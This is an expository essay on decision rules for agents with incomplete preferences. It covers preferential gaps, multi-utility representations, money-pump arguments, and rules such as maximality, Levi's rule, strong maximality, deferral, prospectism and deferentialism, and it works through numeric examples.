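# Decision rules for agents with incomplete preferences, and whether they resist money pumps

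## What incomplete preferences are and what a money pump is

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices should fit its beliefs and preferences. In the standard version, expected utility theory, the agent gives each possible outcome a number called its utility. For each option, it weights the utilities of the possible outcomes by their probabilities and adds them up, then picks the option with the highest total. The utilities can be derived from the agent's preferences only if those preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent prefers one or regards them as equally good.

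An agent has incomplete preferences if, for at least some pairs of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, hold that such preferences are everywhere in ordinary life and that the standard theory has no advice for the people who have them. Of two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so a utility function can't represent a pair of options where neither is better and they aren't equally good. The agent therefore needs some other rule for choosing, and any rule it adopts has to deal with the old money pump objection, that a trader who knows the agent's preferences can get it to pay for something it already had.

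### Preference, indifference and gaps

An agent weakly prefers X to Y, written X ≽ Y, when it regards X as at least as preferable as Y. It strictly prefers X to Y when X ≽ Y holds but Y ≽ X does not, is indifferent between them when both hold, and has a preferential gap between them when neither holds.

Completeness requires that for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, so no pair of options is left unranked. Transitivity requires that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that for a finite set of options, a utility function that matches the agent's ranking exists exactly when the preferences are both complete and transitive.

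Someone who shrugs at a choice may have a gap or may be indifferent. Bales and colleagues use an example to distinguish the two. A flood is about to reach your mother, and an avalanche is about to reach your father. You can save only one. You are close to both, and you have no preference about which of them lives. Then you remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims and nothing to relatives of avalanche victims. If your mother is going to die, you would rather have the counselling than go without. But the counselling doesn't settle whom you should save.

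Suppose you did regard the two rescues as equal in value. Bales and colleagues define two things as equal when neither is better than the other and anything better or worse than one is also better or worse, respectively, than the other. Saving your father with counselling is better than saving him without it, so it would also be better than saving your mother. You would then be rationally required to save your father for the sake of the counselling. Bales and colleagues find that implausible, at least for some agents, and conclude that it was a mistake to call the rescues equal.

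This gives a test. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses the word sweetening for a version of an option that is certainly better in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same, and souring for a version that is certainly worse in one respect. If the agent is indifferent between X and Y, even a tiny sweetening of X makes it prefer X. If it has a gap, a small sweetening can leave the gap where it was. (A large one may well close it.)

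Without some difference of this kind, the distinction would make no practical difference. As *Money-Pump Arguments* points out, one could take an agent with orthodox preferences and relabel all its indifferences as gaps, and the agent would be no easier to exploit than before. Gustafsson therefore stipulates that a gap must survive at least one souring of at least one of its two options, and he treats a supposed gap that survives none as indifference. He also excludes cases where the agent just hasn't compared the two options yet, so a gap exists only if neither option would rank at least as high as the other if the agent did compare them.

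### Whether a gap is a defect

The case of the parents is meant to show that gaps can be rational when values are incommensurable, meaning that no common measure ranks them. Bales and colleagues also give a low-stakes example, in which someone choosing between a picnic and bowling learns that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. She prefers the cheaper picnic to the more expensive one, but she has no preference between bowling and the picnic at either price. These preferences don't seem irrational.

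Their other argument is that there are infinitely many possible outcomes, but a person can perform only finitely many computations in a lifetime. Completeness seems to require a coherent set of preferences over all of these outcomes, which nobody can have, so it makes a poor norm. Gustafsson answers that a preference is a disposition, so an agent needs only a procedure that would rank two options if it compared them. A pocket calculator similarly uses a small procedure to add any two numbers, without storing every sum.

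That seems to answer most or all of the finite-minds argument, but it doesn't answer the argument from incommensurability. A calculator always returns a sum because addition always has an answer, and whether comparison always has an answer is what is in dispute. Someone can apply the procedure to the two rescues with unlimited time and still not rank them.

The disagreement is partly about what a preference is. Many economists treat a preference as nothing more than a pattern of choice. On that view, preferences are almost automatically complete, since an agent that has to take one of two options will take one. Most philosophers regard a preference as a judgement that explains choice, so an agent can choose without having made such a judgement. Many of them add that rationality constrains only the judgements an agent makes and does not require it to judge every pair of options. The Stanford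 Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a middle position, which it traces to Richard Jeffrey and attributes to most decision theorists, that preferences may have gaps as long as the gaps can be filled without violating transitivity or any other requirement of rationality.

*The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) gives more practical reasons for dropping completeness. An observer may have only partial information about a person's preferences, the person may have a limited ability to discriminate between options, or the "agent" may be a group whose members disagree. The first case differs from the others because the person may have a complete ranking that the observer has yet to learn. A model built from the observer's information would still have gaps.

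### Representing gaps with a set of utility functions

A single utility function cannot represent a preferential gap, but a set of utility functions can. The agent prefers X to Y only if every function in the set ranks X higher, and it has a gap between X and Y if the functions disagree about which is better.

Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, traces the formal work back to Robert Aumann, who in 1962 looked for a single function that respects every preference the agent has. Maximizing such a function is safe in one way, since it never selects an option when the agent prefers another that is available. But the function also ranks pairs that the agent does not, and nobody looking at it afterwards could tell the agent's own preferences from the filling. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*,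 showed that a set of functions avoids this. Their result concerns preferences over lotteries, that is, options that yield various prizes with known probabilities. If those preferences meet the usual axioms apart from completeness (and the range of prizes is mathematically well behaved), there is a set of utility functions such that

X ≽ Y if and only if every function in the set gives X at least as high an expected utility as Y.

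Nau works with a more general version in which the agent's probabilities can also be imprecise. When the preferences are complete, his set contains a single function and his theory reduces to the orthodox one.

A small example is enough to show how this works. An agent can hold a prize A or a prize B. A also comes in a soured version, A−, and a sweetened one, A+, and B comes in a sweetened version, B+. The agent's set contains one utility function for each value of k from 5 to 15:

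| Option | Utility | when k = 5 | when k = 10 | when k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A− | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A+ | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| B | k | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| B+ | k + 1 | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Every function gives A+ the value 11 and A the value 10, so the agent prefers A+ to A. It prefers A to A− for the same reason. B ranks below all three versions of A when k is 5 and above all three when k is 15, so the agent has a gap between B and each version. This matches the parents case, where improving one option still doesn't settle how it compares with the other.

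B and B+ have to be compared one function at a time. Each function uses the same value of k for both, so B+ is always exactly one unit higher and the agent prefers it to B. There is no gap between them, even though their ranges overlap (5 to 15 for B and 6 to 16 for B+).

A small improvement to A does not close the gap. Adding a bonus of b raises A's utility to 10 + b, which exceeds B's in every function only if b is greater than 5, so a bonus of 1 or 3 leaves the gap open. With a bonus of exactly 5, A ties with B when k is 15 and wins otherwise. Under the rule of Dubra and colleagues, the agent then prefers the improved A, because its utility is at least as high as B's in every function and higher in some. Evren requires every function to give a strictly preferred option a higher utility, so on his representation a single tie leaves the gap open. He requires this because someone who maximizes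 a function that ties two options may end up with the one the agent likes less.

Fixing k at a single number removes the gaps in the agent's preferences. With k at 7, the order from best to worst is A+, A, A−, B+, B. With k at 13, it is B+, B, A+, A, A−. Each of these is a completion, meaning a complete and transitive ranking (or a utility function for one) that keeps all the agent's existing preferences and compares every pair the agent had left unranked. Jeffrey's condition requires at least one completion to exist, and this agent has many.

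### Money pumps

The best-known money pump exploits cyclic preferences, which violate transitivity. In Gustafsson's version, which he traces to a 1955 article by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, a dean has three contracts to offer a job candidate. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the extra prestige outweighs a slightly lower salary. But she prefers C to A, because the difference in salary is large. She starts with an offer of A. She pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. She now has her original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer her C again.

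A money pump is a series of choices in which an agent who knows the series in advance ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. A money-pump argument is an argument that preferences are irrational if they expose an otherwise rational agent to a money pump in some possible situation.

The words "known in advance" matter because losing money to someone who knows more than you do is no sign of irrationality, and the candidate in the story doesn't know what is coming. Suppose instead that she knows what the dean will offer, and that there will be exactly three offers. If she held B at the last offer, she would pay to get A back. Swapping C for B would therefore leave her with A and $60 down, while refusing would leave her with C and $20 down. She prefers to keep C and can see this from the start, so she pays $20 for C, which she prefers to A even at that price, and stops. Gustafsson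 grants that foresight defeats the traditional pump, but he builds other pumps for cyclic preferences that work even against agents with foresight.

An agent with incomplete preferences can trade in a cycle even if its preferences contain no cycle. Bales and colleagues describe an agent that starts with A and whose only rule is never to choose an option worse than another on offer. It swaps A for B, since B is no worse. It pays ten cents to trade B for B+, which it prefers. It then swaps B+ for A, since A is no worse, and starts again. In the example above, B+ minus any payment smaller than one unit of utility is still better than B on every utility function, so the agent will pay something in each cycle.

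The agent's preferences require it to accept only the trade from B to B+. It could have refused either of the other two, which would have broken the circle. Gustafsson calls a pump forcing when rationality requires the agent to go along at every step. In a non-forcing pump, every step is rationally permitted, but so is refusing at least one of them. The shortest non-forcing pump against a gap has two trades: A for B, then B for A−. An agent that makes both ends up with 9 in every utility function when it could have kept 10. An agent that stops after the first has B, and the trader has swapped one prize for another with no guarantee of profit. This pump is a weaker argument against the agent's preferences than a forcing one, because a defender of gaps can say that the agent should keep its preferences and adopt a better rule for choosing between options they don't rank. Gustafsson therefore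 constructs a forcing pump for incomplete preferences, though it needs further premises, including one about how an agent should guard against its own unpredictable later choices.

Many missed gains involve no loss of this kind. Suppose the agent holds A and knows that it can trade A for B and then B for A+. It has no preference between A and B, so it keeps A. It has lost nothing, but it has missed a gain, because it could have had A+, which it strictly prefers to A. Every loss in a money pump is also a missed gain, since the agent ends up with A− when it could have kept A.

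Gustafsson counts only exploitation as a sign of irrationality, and supports this with an endless series of trades. A trader offers a person more and more money, on the condition that anyone who accepts every trade must return everything and pay extra. Wherever the person stops, stopping one trade later would have brought in more, so even someone with faultless preferences forgoes a sure benefit. If forgoing it were irrational, everyone offered these trades would be irrational. This argument is convincing for endless series, but not for finite series of known offers, where an agent with complete, transitive and stable preferences can always plan its way to the best outcome within reach. If a rule for agents with incomplete preferences leaves them short of a better outcome in a finite series, that still counts against the rule.

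### Four ways of choosing over time

Whether an agent gets money-pumped depends on both its preferences and how it handles a series of choices. The agent in the earlier example holds A and knows it can trade A for B and then B for A−.

A myopic agent judges each choice as if it were the only one it would ever make. It has no preference between A and B, so it may trade A for B. It also has no preference between B and A−, so it may then trade B for A−. It can therefore end up with A− even though it prefers A.

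A naive agent considers all the plans open to it, picks one that looks acceptable now, and takes the first step without asking whether it will carry on. At the start, it rules out ending with A− because it could keep A. Ending with B is acceptable, so it may take the first step towards B. Once it holds B, it can no longer get A. Nothing still available is better than A−, so it may then take A−. Seeing the whole series of choices in advance does not prevent this, because the agent reassesses which plans are acceptable once it holds B.

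Sophisticated choice, also known as backward induction, means predicting one's later choices and working back from them. This method saved the candidate in the dean's office. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Ulysses, who would most like to hear the sirens and then sail home. A naive Ulysses sails past untied and stays on the island for good, whereas a sophisticated one foresees that the song will change his mind and orders the crew to tie him to the mast. Preference gaps make the method harder to apply, because an agent that has no preference between B and A− may be unable to predict which it will take. It can keep A as a precaution, since trading for B might lead to A− and leads to nothing it prefers to A. Gustafsson defends this precaution, and his forcing pump against incomplete preferences relies on it to exploit the agent.

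A resolute agent adopts a plan and keeps to it, even at points where it would have chosen otherwise without the plan. If it trades A for B with the plan of keeping B, it turns down A−, and the pump fails. For an agent with cyclic preferences, resoluteness can mean acting against what it prefers at that moment, which critics find hard to reconcile with the idea of a preference. An agent with a gap can keep B without acting against its preferences, since it does not prefer A− to B. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson also objects to this milder kind of resoluteness. Once the agent holds B, it can no longer keep A, and Gustafsson cannot see why an earlier plan should make it irrational to take A− now.

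## Rules for choosing when outcomes are certain

A choice rule takes a menu, the set of options open to the agent, and returns the options that the agent may choose. It may return several. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, points out that preferences can explain why an agent passed over some options, but if they permit several others, something else must explain which of those it chose.

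When the agent knows each option's outcome, the menus {A, B} and {A, A+, B} are enough to show most of the differences between the proposed rules. As before, the agent strictly prefers A+ to A (written A+ ≻ A) and has a gap between B and each of A and A+.

### Optimality and maximality

Optimality is the strictest of the rules, and the one that theorists most often treat as the standard of rational choice:

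*Optimality permits X if and only if X ≽ Y for every option Y on the menu.*

Optimality permits nothing from {A, B}, because the agent doesn't regard either prize as at least as preferable as the other. It also permits nothing from {A, A+, B}, because the agent prefers A+ to A but can't compare it with B. This is the first form of paralysis, in which the rule forbids the agent to take either of two good prizes. If the menu also included an option the agent preferred to all three, optimality would permit it, even though the agent can't compare B with A or A+. Bradley allows that there may be situations in which no choice is permissible, but he denies that a mere failure to compare two options creates one.

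Maximality asks for less:

*Maximality permits X if and only if there is no option Y on the menu such that Y ≻ X.*

Maximality permits both options from {A, B}, and it permits A+ and B from {A, A+, B}. It permits at least one option from any finite menu, provided the agent's strict preferences don't form a cycle. When preferences are complete, an option that nothing beats is at least as good as every other option, so the two rules agree. The other rules below permit only options that maximality permits, and they differ over which of those to exclude.

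### Options that come top under some completion

One way to tighten maximality is to ask that an option be the best on at least one way of filling the agent's gaps. The philosopher Isaac Levi has defended a rule of this kind since the 1970s. If U is the set of utility functions that the agent may use, then:

*The rule permits X if and only if some function in U gives X at least as high a utility as every other option on the menu.*

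For the agent in the earlier table, the rule permits both A and B from {A, B}, because A ranks highest when k is at most 10 and B ranks highest when k is at least 10. From {A, A+, B}, it permits A+, which ranks highest when k is at most 11, and B, which ranks highest when k is at least 11. Maximality permits the same options in both cases.

The two rules give different results on a menu with a compromise option. *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (Levi 2006) describes two leaders, George and Tony, who must agree on what to do about a war. The table gives their utilities for three policies. It uses 0.4 for the compromise, but Levi allows any number below 0.5.

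| Policy | George | Tony | Equal mix of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay the course | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Phased withdrawal | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cut and run | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

They may use George's function, Tony's, or any weighted average. Maximality permits phased withdrawal, because George ranks it above cutting and running and Tony ranks it above staying, so neither alternative beats it under every function. But it never comes top. Whatever the weights, one of the other two policies gets at least 0.5. Levi's rule therefore forbids it. At 0.6 it would come top under the equal mix, and he would permit all three policies. (George and Tony actually share their values and disagree about probabilities, so the numbers are expected utilities, but Levi applies the same rule when outcomes are certain and an agent has several permissible utility functions.)

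This may seem to conflict with a theorem in Banerjee and Pattanaik's *A note on a property of maximal sets and choice* (1996). They show that when preferences are transitive, maximality permits exactly the options that come top in some complete ordering compatible with those preferences. Such an ordering seems to exist here. George and Tony share no preference among the three policies, so a ranking with phased withdrawal first doesn't contradict anything they agree on.

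Levi excludes that ranking because his utility functions must also preserve the preferences over lotteries that the two men share. Both prefer a coin toss between staying and leaving, which is worth 0.5 to each of them, to phased withdrawal. A utility function that ranked phased withdrawal highest would have to value it at least as highly as the coin toss. So the rule is stricter than maximality only for an agent who has such preferences over lotteries, and only when the coin toss is not on the menu. If it were, maximality would also rule out phased withdrawal.

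Levi also requires U to include all weighted averages of its functions. He reports that Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish accept his rule but not this requirement. Without the averages, the rule would forbid phased withdrawal even at 0.9, where each man considers it nearly as good as his favourite. That is a strange result for a joint decision, so anyone who uses Levi's rule has a reason to include the averages.

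### Suzumura consistency

None of this works unless the agent has at least one completion. The condition that guarantees one bears the name of the economist Kotaro Suzumura. Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura (2002), in *Consistent Rationalizability*, define it as follows:

*If X₁ ≽ X₂, X₂ ≽ X₃, and so on up to Xₙ, then it is not the case that Xₙ ≻ X₁.*

Suzumura consistency rules out any cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict one. If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, transitivity requires that X ≽ Z, whereas Suzumura consistency only rules out a strict preference for Z over X, so it allows a gap between X and Z. Complete preferences have no gaps, so for them the two conditions are equivalent.

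Bradley thinks that an agent with incomplete preferences can reasonably stop at the weaker condition. His example is a teacher who knows her pupils' abilities only within a range:

| Pupil | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

She counts one pupil as better in a subject only if their ranges don't overlap. Ann is better than Bob at maths and not clearly worse at English, so she ranks Ann above Bob. Carol is better than Bob at maths and Bob is better than Carol at English, so she ranks them equal. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, so she leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann above Carol. Bradley says she may draw this conclusion but that rationality doesn't require her to.

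Preferences can have a completion only if they are Suzumura consistent. Suppose an agent has a chain X₁ ≽ X₂ ≽ … ≽ Xₙ and also Xₙ ≻ X₁. A completion is transitive, so it would have to rank X₁ at least as high as Xₙ. But it would also have to keep the strict preference for Xₙ over X₁, which contradicts that ranking.

For the other direction, suppose there is no such cycle. We can then add every comparison that some chain implies, such as Ann over Carol. None of these additions reverses or cancels a strict preference, since that would require a cycle the condition forbids. The result is transitive, and a theorem of Szpilrajn's, which Nishimura and Ok (2018) cite here in *Preference Structures*, shows that we can fill the remaining gaps in any transitive ranking. Nishimura and Ok also stress that a completion must keep strict preferences strict. Otherwise, a ranking on which everything is equal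 would count as a completion of any preferences.

Bradley also claims that Suzumura consistency protects an agent from money pumps, but this is true only of pumps in which each trade takes the agent to something it weakly prefers. An agent with fully transitive preferences can still be pumped by swapping A for B and then B for A− if it has a preferential gap between the two options in each trade.

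### Strong maximality

Suppose the teacher has one prize to award. Maximality permits her to give it to Ann or Carol, since she doesn't rank anyone above either of them. But it forbids Bob, whom she ranks equal to Carol. Bradley objects to this, because he thinks that a rule should permit both of two equally ranked options or neither. He proposes strong maximality instead:

*Strong maximality permits X if and only if no option on the menu is strictly better, by the agent's preferences, than X or than any option linked to X by a chain of indifferences within the menu.*

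One can apply it by repeated elimination:

1. Remove every option that the agent likes strictly less than another on the menu. Bob goes, because of Ann.
2. Remove every option that the agent ranks equal to one already removed. Carol goes, because of Bob.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing more goes. The teacher doesn't rank Ann equal to Bob or Carol, so Ann stays and gets the prize.

Bradley proves that this procedure always leaves at least one option on a finite menu if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. If a cycle did contain a strict preference, the procedure would eliminate every option in it.

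If Bob isn't a candidate, strong maximality permits the teacher to choose either Ann or Carol. The completion rule still requires the teacher to choose Ann, because every completion of the teacher's preferences ranks Ann above Carol whether or not Bob is a candidate.

When preferences are transitive, strong maximality and maximality permit the same options, including in {A, B} and {A, A+, B}. The case for the stricter rule therefore depends on examples like the teacher's, and it isn't clear that she is indifferent between Bob and Carol. They aren't equal by the definition Bales and colleagues use, because Ann is better than Bob but not better than Carol. Each is ahead of the other in one subject, which looks much more like a gap. Bradley suggests a test for telling indifference from incomparability: if two options are indifferent, no third option should be strictly preferred to just one of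 them. His own example fails that test. For anyone who applies it, strong maximality never rules out an option that maximality permits. Strong maximality still matters because Sami Petersen's rule for sequences of choices builds on it.

### Deferring, and keeping what one has

Economists have proposed other rules to explain what people do when they can't compare their options. *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral* (Gerasimou 2016) retells a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to a bookshop, found two attractive encyclopedias, couldn't decide between them and left with neither. He would have bought either one if it had been the only one there. Gerasimou's rule is to choose an optimal option if there is one, and otherwise to put off choosing.

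An agent that follows this rule never picks X over Y on one menu and then Y on another where X is available. Gerasimou argues that this protects it from the money pumps that can exploit an agent that chooses merely undominated options. But Gerasimou accepts that the agent may, as Schelling did, defer even though it considers every option on the menu better than nothing.

There is some evidence that people behave like this. In one treatment of an experiment by Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, subjects were free not to choose. This kind of rule, combined with incomplete preferences, explained their deferrals and choices better than ordinary rational choice did. A rule that describes people well may still be a poor one to build into an agent.

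An earlier model, from Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, adds a condition to maximality:

*The rule permits X if and only if there is no option Y on the menu such that Y ≻ X, and there is at least one option Z on the menu such that X ≻ Z.*

If no option meets both conditions, one version permits every option and another defers. Under a third version, an agent that already holds one of the options keeps that option unless it strictly prefers another, so it refuses any trade that would lower even one utility function in its set.

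| Version | From {A, B} | From {A, A+, B} |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | A or B | A+ |
| May defer | nothing | A+ |
| Holds A | A | A+ |
| Holds B | B | B |

The version in which the agent must choose explains the attraction effect, which Huber, Payne and Puto reported in 1982. When each of two products is better in some respect, some people choose one and some choose the other. If a third product is added that is worse in every respect than only one of them, more people choose the one that beats it. In {A, A+, B}, A is the third product, and its presence leads the agent to choose A+. The version in which the agent may defer explains why Dhar and Simonson found a larger effect when people could decline to choose. Many people offered only the original pair chose neither product.

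The version with a current holding explains status quo bias, as when someone keeps an insurance policy because no other is clearly better. Gerasimou cites a proof by Michael Mandler that an agent following this rule can't be money-pumped. The agent trades only for something it strictly prefers, so if its preferences are transitive, no series of trades can take it from A to A−. But if it holds A, it will refuse B even when B would have led to A+.

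Deferring can also hurt the agent later. *The Effects of Social Pressure on Fundamental Choices* (Giarlotta, Khan and colleagues, 2026) models a person who chooses in two stages. They first discard every option that is worse than another on both personal utility and closeness to what others currently choose. They make the final decision later, when expectations about the future also count. Suppose someone would personally like 14 years of schooling, and people around them average 10. They keep every option from 10 to 14. If they then come to expect a norm of 18, they might want 16, which they have already discarded. The paper shows that this kind of deferral can leave a group worse off.

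An agent could avoid that by discarding no options. *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* studies the rule of leaving options open whenever in doubt. Under the usual assumptions about choices between menus, an agent that follows this rule and is even slightly indecisive must show a preference for flexibility.

### How much to permit, and whether the menu should matter

Optimality can rule out every option, which is a problem unless the agent may do nothing. Maximality always permits at least one option, but it doesn't settle the choice between A and B. Nishimura and Ok add a second relation, which records what the agent chooses from pairs. This relation is complete but may contain cycles, and it is used to select among the undominated options. If the agent chooses B over A when offered the two, then B is the only permissible choice from {A, B}. This gives more definite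 answers, but the agent then acts as if its preferences had no gap between A and B.

The designer must also decide whether an option's permissibility may depend on which other options are available. Some dependence is harmless, as when adding A+ to {A, B} correctly makes A impermissible. But Levi's rule permits phased withdrawal when either alternative is available alone and forbids it when both are, so pairwise comparisons are not enough to apply the rule. Maximality needs only pairwise comparisons, which makes it easier to implement and check.

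Gerasimou's 2012 rule depends on the menu in a more troubling way. From {A, A+, B, B+}, the version that requires a choice permits A+ and B+. Without A, it permits only B+, even though it had already rejected A. A trader who controls the menu could exploit this by adding A− to {A, B} to force the agent to take A, or B− to force it to take B. Under maximality with transitive preferences, and under Levi's rule, adding an option that the rule then rejects never changes which of the others the agent may choose.

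## Prospectism and deferentialism, two rules for uncertain outcomes

The rules so far assume that the agent knows what each option leads to. Usually it doesn't, so its options are gambles. A ranking of the outcomes doesn't settle how to rank the gambles, especially when that ranking has gaps.

Some rules handle uncertainty without using probabilities. Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is best, and maximax picks the option whose best outcome is best. Bales and colleagues find both absurdly extreme. They add that in many real decisions your greatest fear might come true whatever you do, so maximin would permit every option. Preference gaps are a further problem for maximin, because an option that could yield either A or B has no worst outcome if the agent can't rank them.

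The alternative is to keep the probabilities and use the agent's whole set of utility functions. Prospectism and deferentialism both do this, but they give different answers for a simple gamble.

### Opaque sweetening

In *Take the sugar* (2010), the philosopher Caspar Hare considers someone who prefers neither of two prizes, A and B, to the other, even if either one is slightly improved. A coin toss decides which of two closed boxes gets A and which gets B. A second toss decides which box also gets a dollar. The person sees where the dollar goes but not where the prizes went, and may take one box home.

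Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, calls this the puzzle of opaque sweetening, and uses a ski holiday, a beach holiday and a bonus of $20. Call the box with the bonus the sweetened box and the other the plain box. If heads means that A went into the sweetened box, the possible outcomes are:

| Coin | Probability | Sweetened box | Plain box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/2 | A+ | B |
| Tails | 1/2 | B+ | A |

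You may obviously take the sweetened box, but it is unclear whether you may also take the plain one. Hare extends the standard theory in two ways, one that permits taking the plain box and one that forbids it.

### Prospectism

The prospect of an option is the list of outcomes it might have, each paired with the probability that the agent gives it. Hare's prospectism judges options by their prospects alone:

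*Prospectism permits X if and only if, under at least one completion of the agent's preferences, X has at least as high an expected utility as every other option.*

When outcomes are certain, this is the completion rule from the previous section.

For the agent in the earlier table, A is worth 10, A+ is worth 11, B is worth k and B+ is worth k + 1, where k can be anywhere from 5 to 15. The sweetened box therefore has an expected utility of (11 + k + 1)/2, or (12 + k)/2, and the plain box has one of (10 + k)/2.

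| Box | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetened | 8.5 | 11 | 13.5 |
| Plain | 7.5 | 10 | 12.5 |

The sweetened box is ahead by exactly 1 under every completion, so prospectism requires you to take it.

This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Doody's *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* gives a general proof. For any utility function u in the agent's set, the sweetened box leads by

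½[u(A+) − u(A)] + ½[u(B+) − u(B)].

Both bracketed terms are positive because the agent prefers A+ to A and B+ to B. How A compares with B makes no difference, since each box has the same chance of containing either.

Without the bonus, the two boxes would have equal expected utility under every completion. Under prospectism, the agent would therefore be indifferent between the boxes, even though it has a preferential gap between the prizes. Adding any bonus to one box makes the agent prefer that box.

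The same paper also states prospectism as a rule about preference, which says that you should prefer one option to another if every completion ranks the first higher. The two versions agree when you choose between two options, but they can differ when there are three, as maximality and Levi's rule did over phased withdrawal.

The idea predates its name. Bales and colleagues credit Paul Weirich with an extremely similar proposal and note that he cites I. J. Good as a predecessor. Doody dates Weirich's proposal to 2004 and Good's to 1952, and groups Levi's rule and the representation by Dubra and colleagues with them.

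Dubra and colleagues' framework implies prospectism's verdict because it defines a lottery solely by its prizes and their probabilities. On that definition, the plain box and a sweetened box without its bonus are the same lottery, since each offers an even chance of A or B. An agent whose preferences fit their representation therefore prefers the sweetened box, and even maximality would require it to take that box. Permitting the plain box requires a framework that also represents which outcomes occur together.

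### Deferentialism

If you looked inside the boxes before choosing, you would find either A+ and B or B+ and A. You have no preference between the two items in either case, so you could take the plain box without acting irrationally. You know this before you look, so Hare's deferentialism permits you to take the plain box without looking.

A review of Hare's 2013 book *The Limits of Kindness* illustrates the difference between the two rules with a rescue. You can save one person in three hours or a different person in two and a half. Suppose you would have no preference if you knew who was where. Then deferentialism allows you to have no preference when you don't know, because you would have none once you learned all the facts. But if each person is equally likely to be in either place, prospectism requires the quicker rescue.

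This idea needs some way of weighing the states of the world against each other, since a better-informed self won't always reach the same verdict in all of them. Doody sketches how to do it. For each state, choose a utility function from the agent's set, subject to certain constraints, and then calculate expected utilities as usual. Written in the same form as prospectism:

*Deferentialism permits X if and only if there is some way of assigning a completion to each state, possibly a different one for different states, under which X has at least as high an expected utility as every other option.*

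Within a single state, the agent must use the same completion to value every option's outcome. Otherwise it could favour an option just by switching completions between options.

To apply this to the boxes, let k have the value h if the coin landed heads and t if it landed tails:

| Coin | Sweetened box | Plain box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 11 | h |
| Tails | t + 1 | 10 |
| Expected utility | (12 + t)/2 | (10 + h)/2 |

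The plain box does at least as well whenever h is at least 2 more than t. With h at 15 and t at 5, for example, its expected utility is 12.5 and the sweetened box's is 8.5. The sweetened box does better when h and t are equal, so deferentialism permits either box.

Prospectism differs from deferentialism only in requiring that h and t be equal. It lets you compare A and B however you like, but you must compare them the same way whether the coin landed heads or tails. Deferentialism lets you treat B as the much better prize if the coin landed heads and A as the much better prize if it landed tails.

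The changing numbers represent the fact that, in each state, the agent's preferences permit taking the plain box. A deferentialist can use them without believing that B really is better on heads, and can accept that the coin has no effect on how good the prizes are.

### Testing an option under each rule

With only two options, X and Y, prospectism permits X if X's expected lead over Y in utility is zero or more on at least one utility function in the set. The expected lead is the sum of X's leads in each state, weighted by the probabilities of the states. The same function is used in every state, and the lead is negative where X is behind.

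Under deferentialism, we take the function most favourable to X in each state, then weight and add the leads in the same way. The rule permits X if the total is zero or more. For the plain box, the most favourable function gives a lead of 4 on heads (15 against 11) and 4 on tails (10 against 6), so the total is 4.

This test assumes that the constraints allow any combination of functions from the agent's set. If they do, deferentialism permits everything that prospectism permits, because the agent could use the same function in every state. The rules therefore disagree only when deferentialism permits an option that prospectism forbids.

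At least one constraint is needed, because the unit in which a utility function measures value is arbitrary. Suppose the coin is biased, with a 60% chance of heads, and you have to choose between these gambles:

| Coin | Probability | Gamble X | Gamble Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.6 | A+ | A |
| Tails | 0.4 | B | B+ |

X's utility is 1 higher than Y's on heads and 1 lower on tails, so its expected utility is 0.2 higher, whatever k is in either state. Both rules therefore require X, although you would prefer Y if you knew that the coin had landed tails. If you could multiply the tails function by 10, Y's expected utility would be 3.4 higher than X's, even though your preferences hadn't changed. So the functions have to share a scale across states. They do in the running example, because every function gives A and A+ the values 10 and 11.

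### Where the rules agree

Now suppose there is only one box. It contains either A or B, depending on a coin toss, and you can take the box with a dollar or without it. This is a simplified version of another of Hare's cases.

| Coin | Probability | Box and dollar | Box alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/2 | A+ | A |
| Tails | 1/2 | B+ | B |

Taking the dollar raises your utility by 1 in each state, whichever utility function you use there, so both rules require you to take it. The gap between A and B doesn't matter because you never have to compare them.

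Both rules permit choosing either box in a case from Bales and colleagues. One of the two boxes is again sweetened with a dollar, but a die replaces the coin. If it lands on six, A goes into the sweetened box and B into the plain one. Otherwise they go the other way round.

| Die | Probability | Sweetened box | Plain box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 1/6 | A+ | B |
| Not six | 5/6 | B+ | A |

The sweetened box now has an expected utility of (16 + 5k)/6, and the plain box has (50 + k)/6. The plain box does at least as well if k is 8.5 or lower. When k is 5, the plain box has about 9.2 and the sweetened box has about 6.8. When k is 15, the sweetened box has the higher expected utility, about 15.2 compared with 10.8. Prospectism therefore permits either box, and so does deferentialism, since it permits everything that prospectism does.

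The sweetened box now probably contains B, and the plain box probably contains A. The difference in value between the prizes no longer cancels out, and it is large enough to outweigh the bonus, whichever prize is taken to be better.

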